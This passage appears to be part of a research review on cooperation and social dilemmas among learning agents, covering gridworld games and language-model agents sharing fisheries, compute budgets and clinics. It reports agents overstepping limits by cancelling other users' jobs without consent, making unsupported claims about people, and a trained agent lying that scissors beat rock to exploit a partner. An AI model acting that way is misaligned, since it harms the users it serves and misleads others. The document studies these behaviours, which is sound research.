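Even with fully shared rewards, seven agents in Harvest collected less than one agent alone. They would all have gained if one of them had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. Fully shared rewards leave no conflict of interest, so the remaining gap must come from the difficulty of learning to coordinate.

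### Two problems in Cleanup

In Cleanup, groups of five selfish agents had earlier failed almost completely, and that failure now seems partly due to how the agents were prepared. Willis and colleagues first trained an agent in an easier version, where waste never rose above the level at which apples stop growing, so any cleaning produced some apples. They then used this agent's policy to initialize the others.

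Selfish agents prepared in this way did clean the river. In one episode with seven agents, three cleaned first, left to pick apples once these appeared, and returned to cleaning only when the apples ran out. The orchard therefore still produced fewer apples than it could have. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples.

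Preparation thus led selfish agents to do some cleaning, and sharing increased it to a sufficient level. The near-total failure in 2018 seems to have come from both a conflict of interest and the agents' failure to learn that cleaning was worthwhile even for a selfish agent.

### Mushrooms: a dilemma that wasn't there

Externality Mushrooms looks like a textbook public goods dilemma. An agent chooses between mushrooms that benefit different members of the group:

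| Mushroom | Reward to the agent that eats it | Reward to each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 |

There are also orange mushrooms, which destroy red ones and so serve as a punishment. Considering only the reward from a single mushroom, a selfish agent should eat red. A red mushroom adds s, the share of their own rewards that agents keep, to the eater's exchanged reward, while a green one adds 0.4 whatever s is. Green is therefore better for the eater only if agents keep less than 40 per cent of their rewards.

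Yet after the staged training, the group's total reward fell slightly as the agents exchanged more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues then drew a Schelling diagram to find out why. Their cooperators came from the staged training and ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others, while their defectors had trained in the full group of five from the beginning. Both had learned only from their own rewards.

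An agent generally did better with the cooperative policy. The group's total was highest when one of the five agents defected, but one of the paper's conditions for a social dilemma is that each additional cooperator must raise the total. The game was therefore not a social dilemma for these policies.

Growth explains the reversal. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and an agent gains from every green mushroom that anybody eats later. Suppose that each mushroom eaten leads, with probability q, to one more of its colour, which any of the five agents is equally likely to eat. Without discounting, the original mushroom is then worth

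- 1 + 0.2q/(1 − q) to the agent if it is red;
- 0.4/(1 − q) to the agent if it is green.

The red and green mushrooms are worth the same at q = 0.75, but at q = 0.9 the red one is worth 2.8 and the green one 4. The model is simplified and its probabilities are invented, but it shows how a choice that looks generous can be the best one for a selfish agent.

Agents that began in the full group almost always ate red mushrooms. Most of the benefit of eating a green mushroom comes many steps later, when another agent eats, so PPO had trouble crediting it to the original choice. The agents settled into a poor outcome that each could have improved by changing only its own behavior.

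Staged training avoids this because a lone player gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom and only 1 from a red one. With two players, the immediate rewards are equal. By the time green mushrooms give a smaller immediate reward than red ones, the agents have long been eating them and can experience their later benefits.

Willis and colleagues' diagram can't rule out a dilemma between other policies. A blue mushroom gives nothing directly to the agent that eats it, but it gives the group 3 in total, compared with 2 for a green one. A group that had learned to live on blue mushrooms might be better off and also easier to exploit. Guo and colleagues state in the documentation for their SocialJax software that a Schelling diagram can prove that a game is a dilemma but can't prove that it isn't, because the agents may not have learned the best actions.

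### Nine games in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues reached a different result in their own version of Mushrooms. The 2026 edition of SocialJax contains nine games, and they trained agents in each with individual rewards, fully shared rewards and three degrees of sharing in between. The last column of this table gives the smallest degree of sharing tested that achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return, on a scale from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (fully shared reward).

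| Game | Motive to defect | Individual reward | Half shared | Fully shared | Sharing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | fear | 39 | 162 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Harvest, open map | fear | 67 | 283 | 420 | 1 |
| Harvest, two rooms | fear | 71 | 311 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, partnership | fear | 69 | 292 | 342 | 0.75 |
| Mushrooms | fear | 232 | 415 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Gift Refinement | fear | 105 | 299 | 505 | 1 |
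| Cleanup | greed | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Coop Mining | greed | 446 | 741 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | greed | 144 | 260 | 227 | 0.5 |

Three of these games are new here. In Gift Refinement, a token triples each time an agent gives it away, up to twice, so one token can become nine if agents trust one another to pass gifts on. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or gold with one to three partners for 8 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" resources, and when two agents meet, their payoffs depend on what both have collected.

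In the six games with fear, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. The difficulty was reaching and maintaining full cooperation. The two-room map of Harvest could withstand a single defector, unlike the open map, because an agent that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second. In the three games with greed, an agent did better by defecting once enough others cooperated. In Cleanup, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and any additional agent did better by not cleaning the river.

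The return in Cleanup fell from 1,780 to 970 when rewards went from half shared to fully shared. Full sharing removes every conflict of interest, so the drop must come from a failure of learning. When all seven agents receive the same reward, an agent has trouble telling whether its own actions earned it, and an agent that does nothing still receives it. Keeping some individual reward seems to make learning easier, although it leaves some conflict.

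A higher return after sharing is equally ambiguous. In Mushrooms, sharing raised the return from 232 to 415, and Guo and colleagues' diagram showed fear. But their selfish agents had no staged training. Sharing also immediately increases the reward for eating a green mushroom, so it may have helped agents discover a choice that was already in their own interest. The two versions of the game also differ. In SocialJax, an agent must stand still while digesting a mushroom, and eating an orange one reduces everyone's reward by 0.2.

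### The Stag Hunt on a grid

In 2024, Yasir and colleagues had already found a clear case of agents missing an outcome that both preferred. In three versions of a Stag Hunt with a randomly moving stag, the agents gathered plants although hunting gave far higher rewards. The researchers repeated each version five times. For the three that failed, they also searched for better learning settings and trained the agents for twelve times as long, but the results did not improve.

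They then estimated the payoffs by pairing these gatherers with agents that had learned to hunt through staged training. In the version with random starting positions, two hunters averaged 8.4 each and two gatherers about 2. When a hunter was paired with a gatherer, the hunter got 0.4 and the gatherer got 2. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt, with fear but no greed.

By the usual definition, hunting is risk-dominant here, meaning it is the better choice for a player that is unsure of its partner. Yasir and colleagues instead describe gathering as risk-dominant. Against a partner equally likely to hunt or gather, a trained hunter averages 4.4 and a gatherer 2. Hunting is worthwhile as long as the partner hunts at least about a fifth of the time.

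Fear of the partner is therefore a weak explanation, and another experiment by Yasir and colleagues is further evidence against it. They trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, which removes any conflict of interest, but the policy still did poorly in the same three versions. The more likely cause is that agents acting at random rarely corner a randomly moving stag together, so they get little chance to learn what hunting is worth.

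### Changing the rewards or changing the learners

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) changed the rewards. They placed 448 producers of a shared resource and 192 pure consumers on a ring of 64 patches. The agents couldn't change type, but they learned where to move. Each received a crowding penalty equal to a twentieth of the number of agents on its patch.

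The tenth agent to join a patch loses 0.5 to crowding and lowers the payoffs of the nine others by 0.05 each, a total of 0.45 that its own reward doesn't include. Total welfare was 2,199 when agents moved at random but 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate, mainly because the producers crowded onto the richest patches. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the loss, even though Zhang and Zhao measured welfare by the original payoffs.

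This points to a conflict of interest, but not conclusively. The size of the loss depended on how fast each type learned, even though the payoffs stayed the same. In one of the ten-seed comparisons, welfare was only 1,599 when producers learned four times as fast as consumers. A charge imposed promptly can also make the effects of crowding easier to learn, much as prompt guilt helped in Cleanup and late guilt did not.

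Weng and Lee kept the payoffs fixed and changed the learners. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players shared one network, cooperation collapsed when they explored more. Dividing the players at random into ten groups, each with its own network, made cooperation more robust. Adding information about how far training had progressed and how much the players were exploring also helped. Every version had the same conflict of interest, so the payoffs alone can't explain the collapse.

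### Why the results are hard to compare

Many of these findings rest on five training runs. If a group collapses in one run out of five on average, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of five runs will show it. Small numbers of runs can mislead even with single agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of Atari games in which comparing averages over five runs per game made a meaningless change look beneficial more than half the time. Willis and colleagues' statistical test gives some protection against this, but the Schelling diagrams also need care. Theirs used policies from one training run for each side, however many episodes those policies then played.

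Comparing new results with old ones is also difficult. Guo and colleagues point out that the developers of Melting Pot 2.0 did not release the code for the learning algorithms behind their reported results. The open-source version of Cleanup and Harvest by Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019), *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, came with results for untuned PPO but none for A3C, the algorithm used in the 2018 experiments. SocialJax helps because its code is public and it runs at least 50 times faster than the available Melting Pot training software, which makes more runs practical. But its listed settings for Cleanup specify a single random seed.

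Guo and colleagues found that agents with separate networks had almost the same learning curves as agents that shared one, which settled one doubt about their results.

The diagnosis also depends on which policies the researchers call cooperative. In Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that defecting brought a higher reward no matter how many others cooperated, whereas Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed. Willis and colleagues took their cooperators from training at the self-interest level, while Guo and colleagues took theirs from training on a fully shared reward. The two studies also used episodes of different lengths.

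Coins is an even clearer example. Guo and colleagues report no greed in it, but in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment, a player facing a steady cooperator scored far more by taking every coin than by cooperating. Taking an extra coin always brings an immediate reward, so Guo and colleagues' defectors may just have been worse at collecting coins. Their paper also lists Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires greed.

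The term "selfish" can be just as ambiguous. In SocialJax, agents with a social value orientation of 0 degrees, labelled individualistic, earned about 6 in Mushrooms, while agents trained on their individual rewards earned 232. A preferred angle of 0 penalises an agent whenever the others earn something, so these agents had a reason beyond ordinary self-interest to avoid green mushrooms. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, a 2025 conference paper, similarly concludes that researchers need to define cooperation clearly before they measure it.

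A game's type can change between episodes. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a successor to SocialJax for language-model agents, varies the map and the hidden rules, and checks whether each configuration meets the conditions for a dilemma.

### A sequence of tests

A reader faced with a group of agents that does badly could look for the cause in this order:

1. Train one agent alone, or one controller for the whole group. If it fails too, the task is hard to learn, and there may be no conflict to explain. A controller has more actions to coordinate, so its failure is less conclusive than a lone agent's.
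2. Train the group on a fully shared reward. This removes the conflict, so any gap between the result and a known better outcome comes from learning. An improvement over individual rewards does not yet prove a conflict, because sharing can also make benefits easier to notice.
3. Teach the agents the better behaviour in stages, then give them back their individual rewards and keep training. If the behaviour lasts, as it did with green mushrooms, they had probably failed to find something in their own interest. If it breaks down, a conflict is more likely.
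4. Train a new selfish agent against a fixed group of cooperators, and another against a fixed group of defectors. This looks for greed and fear without relying on defectors that happened to emerge from an earlier run.
5. If defecting does pay, lower s until the selfish group recovers, to find out how large the conflict is.

Each step needs enough runs to catch outcomes that occur only sometimes, and preferably a second learning algorithm. PPO and Q-learning agents reached different outcomes in the commons game, so a conclusion based on one of them may reflect the algorithm more than the game. In many games, conflicts of interest and failures of learning will both contribute to poor outcomes, as they did in Cleanup.

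### What the rules determined and what training added

In Harvest, agents with the same objective sustained the apples in groups of up to four but exhausted them in groups of five or more, so the collapse is not a type (a) outcome. Larger groups would find restraint harder because each agent bears a smaller share of the damage, so this effect belongs under (b). The specific threshold of five agents belongs under (c).

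The self-interest level divides in a similar way. In the coin game, the payoff formula gives exactly 0.6, a clear case of (b). For Harvest and Cleanup, the rules were enough to show that selfish agents would need to share something, but the estimates of about 0.3 required training and may change with another algorithm or more runs.

Mushrooms belongs under (c). Willis and colleagues write that the result was not immediately apparent from the design. Someone might have worked out from the growth rules that green mushrooms were the better choice for a selfish agent, but would then have wrongly predicted what agents that began in the full group would learn. Those agents and the staged ones had the same rewards and rules and, by the end, the same number of companions, but they learned to eat different mushrooms. The Stag Hunt also belongs under (c), because its payoffs favoured hunting in all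 eight versions but the agents learned to hunt in only five.

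## Language-model agents sharing resources, 2024 to 2026

The gridworld agents started training with no knowledge of the games and learned each one by playing it thousands of times. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and then on following instructions, can play a game it has not seen before because its prompt explains the rules. In most experiments with such agents, the model is not trained on the game, so its behaviour changes during an episode only because its input includes what has happened so far.

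Language-model agents get an instruction, such as to catch as many fish as possible, instead of a reward rule, and a model may follow it closely or hardly at all. The model also has habits from its general training and probably some knowledge of the tragedy of the commons. In many of these experiments, the agents can talk to each other, unlike those in Gathering and Harvest. For the three-part test, the instruction therefore replaces the training objective, and type (c) means that the result could be discovered only by running the agents.

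### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same language model fish in one lake. Each month the agents privately choose how many tons to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, but if less than five tons is left, it never recovers. A run lasts up to 12 months.

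The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If every agent takes 12 tons, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third.

Each agent has a reason to take more than its share. If the catch leaves the lake less than half full, an extra ton left behind becomes two tons the next month. A lone fisher would get both tons, but one of five equal sharers gets only 0.4 of a ton. An agent can still benefit from restraint if the others respond to it, and GovSim's agents can see who overfished and complain.

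GovSim also has a shared pasture and a shared river that factories pollute, both with the same mathematics as the lake. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting:

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
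| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

In 15 runs per model, GPT-4o succeeded eight times and Claude-3 Opus seven, so the order of these top two models means little. The difference between them and the eight models that never succeeded is much clearer. The replication *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely confirmed the results, including the advantage of larger models.

Most failures seem to have come from poor reasoning about the lake rather than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. A model's score on this test predicted its survival time in GovSim very well (R² = 0.92). Without discussion, the better models overused the resource by about 22 per cent more.

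Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. They took the idea from moral philosophy, where asking "what if everybody did that?" is called universalization. But the sentence also gave the sustainable amount as a number, which many models had failed to work out for themselves, so the number may have contributed as much to the gain as the moral reasoning did.

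Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined them, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The newcomer reduced the survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one successful run, the original agents persuaded it to take smaller catches.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) built the universalization question into a learning rule and trained Q-learners on GovSim's fishery. An agent updates its estimate for an action only when every agent chooses that action at the same step, so the estimate approaches the return an agent would get if everyone acted alike. Such matches are rare when agents explore separately. Five agents choosing at random among ten actions all agree once in 10,000 steps on average. The agents therefore share a source of random numbers and try the same actions together, which makes the method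 work for large groups.

Groups of up to 200 of these agents sustained the fishery with equal catches, and the other learning methods did worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are vulnerable to defection, since an agent can profit by taking more while the others hold back.

### Newer models under scarcity

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on GovSim's lake scenario. Each of the five agents now needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that passed took effect.

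| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Catch that five agents need | Full run without starvation, no laws | Full run without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Without laws, nearly half the runs ended in collapse or starvation even when fish were plentiful. It is uncertain whether laws helped, because the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, because an agent in the original lake could catch nothing for a month without harm.

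The smallest lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but when a preview named the victim, only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. Rehm replayed one law with small changes. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The treasury could keep everyone fed if the agents passed a law to distribute it, because a well-managed lake would fall short by at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the 12 rounds. In ten of the eleven successful runs, the community kept all five members.

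In a second test of scarcity, *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity at night from a shared reserve that partly refilled each day. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running and could cut some of its demand. The researchers ran the test with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

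All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the agents needed energy. They drained it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent higher, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents' own supply later fell.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve would last with four purely self-interested optimisers using a discount factor of 0.95, so selfishness does not explain this result. The models' behaviour looked more like that of optimisers that care less about the future. Nobody had told the models how much to discount the future, so their effective level of patience was their own.

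### When helping costs the helper

One-round games remove the incentive to think ahead that agents have when they share lakes and reserves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and found that all of them defected throughout. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had reported that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, but in *CoopEval* models defected whether or not they used such reasoning.

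Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, or sign contracts that moved payments between them. Contracts and mediation worked best. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 2. If both sign a contract under which a defector pays a cooperating partner 2, each player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating.

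Repetition was much less effective when partners varied. In a simulated population where better-scoring models became more common, cooperation rose under these mechanisms. Models that look selfish in a single round can therefore cooperate well under suitable rules.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how closely models follow a private incentive. An agent can earn 0.35 by doing its own task, or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. Uncovering it brings the team 1 point in total, of which the agent gets a share α. Helping is therefore in its own interest when

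α > 0.35 + k

With a cost of 0.10, the agent needs at least 45 per cent of the benefit for helping not to lower its own score. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped just below this threshold and always helped just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

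Fable 5 was less generous in a fuller version of the game, in which its partner was another copy of the model instead of a script. It helped only 5.6 per cent of the time when helping cost 0.15, even though both agents would have gained by helping each other.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

These games have explicit payoffs, whereas people usually give an agent a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from the same resource. It compared a single coordinator agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

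The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each: Qwen3.8-max, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The environments were as follows:

- In the compute budget (25 scenarios), 4 to 16 researchers have jobs that need more tokens, the units of text a model processes, than their shared budget allows.
- In the merge queue (3 scenarios), four developers need code changes tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines for testing.
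- In the clinic (24 scenarios), urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so an agent has to move a routine patient and find that patient a new time.
- In the personal assistant environment (25 scenarios), 4 to 16 people place a joint order or booking, and one of them has a specific request.

All but the merge queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, with 74 scenarios. The teams that could talk still did worse than the coordinator in every environment:

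| Environment and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal assistant environment, the coordinator met the specific request about twice as often as the team. Teams without messages reached only 7 and 2 per cent of the best value in the compute budget.

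In one of the compute scenarios, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and take 15 hours. If nobody pauses or cancels anything, the budget runs out after about five hours, when each job is roughly a third done, and almost nothing gets finished. A better plan could complete all 40 of the jobs that one researcher needs for a launch review (72 million tokens) and five of another's ten (27 million). The owner of the largest job has told its agent that the work can wait until Friday.

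For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so the number of agents may not explain the whole drop. Lower participation, later starts and spending tokens on unfinished jobs were all associated with lower scores.

The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank a colleague's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. This resembles the commons game, where tagging rivals kept the apples from running out. However, the researchers only observed the association here and did not test it by removing the ability to cancel jobs.

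In the personal assistant environment, at least one agent changed the shared order against the specific request in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5's episodes and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results. Claude models judged consent and unsupported claims, and the researchers did not check these judgements against human ones.

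### Divided aims, information and authority

An agent with one user has a narrower aim than a coordinator, knows less, and is not clearly in charge of the whole resource. The main comparison changes all three at once. Testing a team whose agents each received every user's request and were told to serve everybody would have helped to separate their effects.

The clinic comes closest to isolating the effect of information. In half its scenarios, a patient's first call contained all the facts that made the case urgent, and in the other half those facts were spread over two to five calls.

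| Model | Coordinator's lead with the facts together | Coordinator's lead with the facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 points | 35.7 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 points | 25.3 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.5 points | 14.8 points |
| Opus 5 | 12.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 points | 8.4 points |

For the first three models, most of the gap appeared only when the facts were scattered. By contrast, in 80 per cent of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the episode, but the patient still had no timely appointment. The agents often booked a later day because they would not displace a routine patient. Opus 5 teams did better without messages, at 81.0 per cent, than with them, at 69.5 per cent.

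The remedies that worked also differed between environments:

| Environment | Remedy | Result for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | a team lead told to rank jobs by value | better than the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Merge queue | a lead, a stated order of priority and a decision about which change to drop | 97% for both, above the coordinator |
| Clinic | instructions to book the same day, act on facts from any caller and finish the booking before hanging up | 95.3% and 91.8%, above the coordinator |
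| Personal assistant | a block on checkout until the agent has read its messages | met the request in 73.1% and 62.3% of previously failed episodes, against 45.5% and 30.3% when simply rerun |

A lead's formal control mattered less than one might expect. When agents shared a compute budget, teams with a lead who could only give advice also did better than teams without one. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority. Restricting checkout to a lead barely helped the personal assistants, whose main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed to the order before the message reached its context.

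However, the teams that beat the coordinator had an unfair advantage. In the compute budget, the lead had instructions to put tokens where they did the most good rather than share them equally, whereas the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". The clinic's team also had extra booking rules that its coordinator lacked.

These results suggest that divided information and unclear responsibility explain much of the gap and that conflicting aims explain less, because most of the loss disappeared after the remedies even though each agent still had its own user. The evidence is weaker in the compute-budget scenario, where agents were also told to follow the lead's decisions, which partly replaced their users' aims. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the scenarios to allow sensible compromises, so conflict might explain a larger share of the gap if all the users refused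 to give way.

### Training language models on their own rewards

None of these models had learned from the game it was playing. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rewarding each agent only for its own success. Their work is the most direct test of whether the earlier results for small networks also hold for language models.

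They used three two-player games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. In another, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. A hand of rock, paper or scissors decides who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. Each player sees only its own hand, so they have to talk to find out who has which value. Both then say how many coins they want, and if they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their demands.

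If both players ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player with the low value asks for nothing, the other gets all ten coins, worth 100 points, which raises the average to 50. The player who concedes loses 5 points and its partner gains 50. Since either player is equally likely to have the high value, both gain on average if each concedes when its value is low.

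Under ordinary training, agents lost even this easy form of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out cooperating more than a greedy player would, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins. Pairs of Qwen agents trained this way ended at 27.5 points each per round, compared with 49.9 for pairs trained on the sum of both rewards.

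Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which rewards reciprocity. Let A₁ be how much better an action turned out for the agent than expected, and A₂ the same for its partner. The method replaces A₁ in the learning update with

A₁ + c × A₂

where c is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. With invented values of −5 for the agent that concedes and +50 for its partner, conceding becomes more likely only when c is above 0.1. An agent whose partner has just cheated it has a negative c and learns to refuse.

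Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points in Trust-and-Split when paired with each other. They scored only slightly less than greedy partners, 26.2 points to 30.0, but they exploited partners that always cooperated. Training failed in two of eight runs, which ended in greedy play. A different model, Olmo3 7B, produced garbled text in all three attempts. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards.

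A fixed model can be easy for a trained one to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to think only briefly. The Qwen agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and used this to ask for the coins, and the larger model accepted. When a new learner instead faced a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly found that trained language-model agents could steer a learning partner towards exploitable play in some repeated games and towards cooperation in others.

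Training against older copies of themselves made the agents cooperate only when the researchers also used the c × A₂ term. This is consistent with the findings of Weis and colleagues, whose small sequence-model agents had to infer their partner's policy, because those agents faced many random strategies, not just earlier versions of one greedy player.

### Programs that play for everyone

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) returned to Cleanup and Gathering but removed most of the conflict of interest. As in Gallego's earlier experiment with Gathering, a language model wrote one program for all the players. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, revised the instructions, feedback and helper code given to the first model, and kept any change that raised a chosen measure of the group's success.

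There were ten players in Cleanup, where cleaning now cost the cleaner 1 point. The choice of measure made a large difference to the worst-off player. These results are for programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| What the second model tried to raise | Reward per step, all ten players | Episode return of the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|
| The group's total reward | 3.20 | −211 |
| The return of the worst-off player | 3.16 | 290 |

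The programs made some players clean permanently under the first measure but had the players take turns under the second, which lowered the group's reward by only about 1 per cent. The reward fell further, from 3.12 to 2.57, with programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gathering, where nobody has to clean, raising the total reward was enough to produce nearly equal returns.

The cooperation in these programs comes from optimising all the players' behaviour together, and Gallego states that it is not an equilibrium of self-interested agents. In the first row of the table, for example, a permanent cleaner has a return of −211 and would do better by standing still for the whole episode. Taking turns removes this problem, but a player could probably still gain by skipping its turn while the other nine cleaned. Gallego's programs show that good solutions to Cleanup exist and that a language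 model can find them, but they do not show that separate agents would keep to them.

### Which comparisons with the gridworlds are sound

GovSim's results belong under (c). They do not fit (a), because every model had the same instructions and only some preserved the resource. The rules alone do not explain the results either, since models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, which are mathematically identical. The drained energy reserve also belongs under (c), because the rules would have allowed patient, self-interested agents to preserve it.

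Defection in CoopEval's one-round games belongs under (b) if the model follows the payoffs. Malenfant's experiment shows that this condition can't be assumed, since the threshold formula predicts GPT-5.6 Sol's choices almost perfectly but fails for Fable 5. Even when we know a language model's instructions and the game completely, we may still be uncertain about the agent's actual aims.

"Worse Together" found that teams struggled when facts were scattered among agents, which was foreseeable from the set-up. Only running the teams could show that most members of a large team would do nothing, or that Opus 5's clinic teams would do better without messages.

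The soundest comparison is between Piche and colleagues' models and the earlier independent learners. In both cases, each agent learned from its own reward in a repeated game, and the same calculation explains why defection wins at first. Once the learning method is known, the greedy outcome belongs under (b). General training on human text did not prevent that outcome. The question of which two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs would fail belongs under (c).

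GovSim has the same incentives as the commons game, but the process that led to collapse was different. The gridworld agents exhausted their apples as they became more skilful, whereas more capable language models preserved the lake for longer. "Worse Together" resembles the commons game even less, because its agents had not learned selfish behaviour from a reward and much of their trouble was in passing on facts and taking responsibility. Gallego's programs play by nearly the same rules as the agents in Cleanup, but all ten players had the same author, so none had to overcome the temptation to free-ride.
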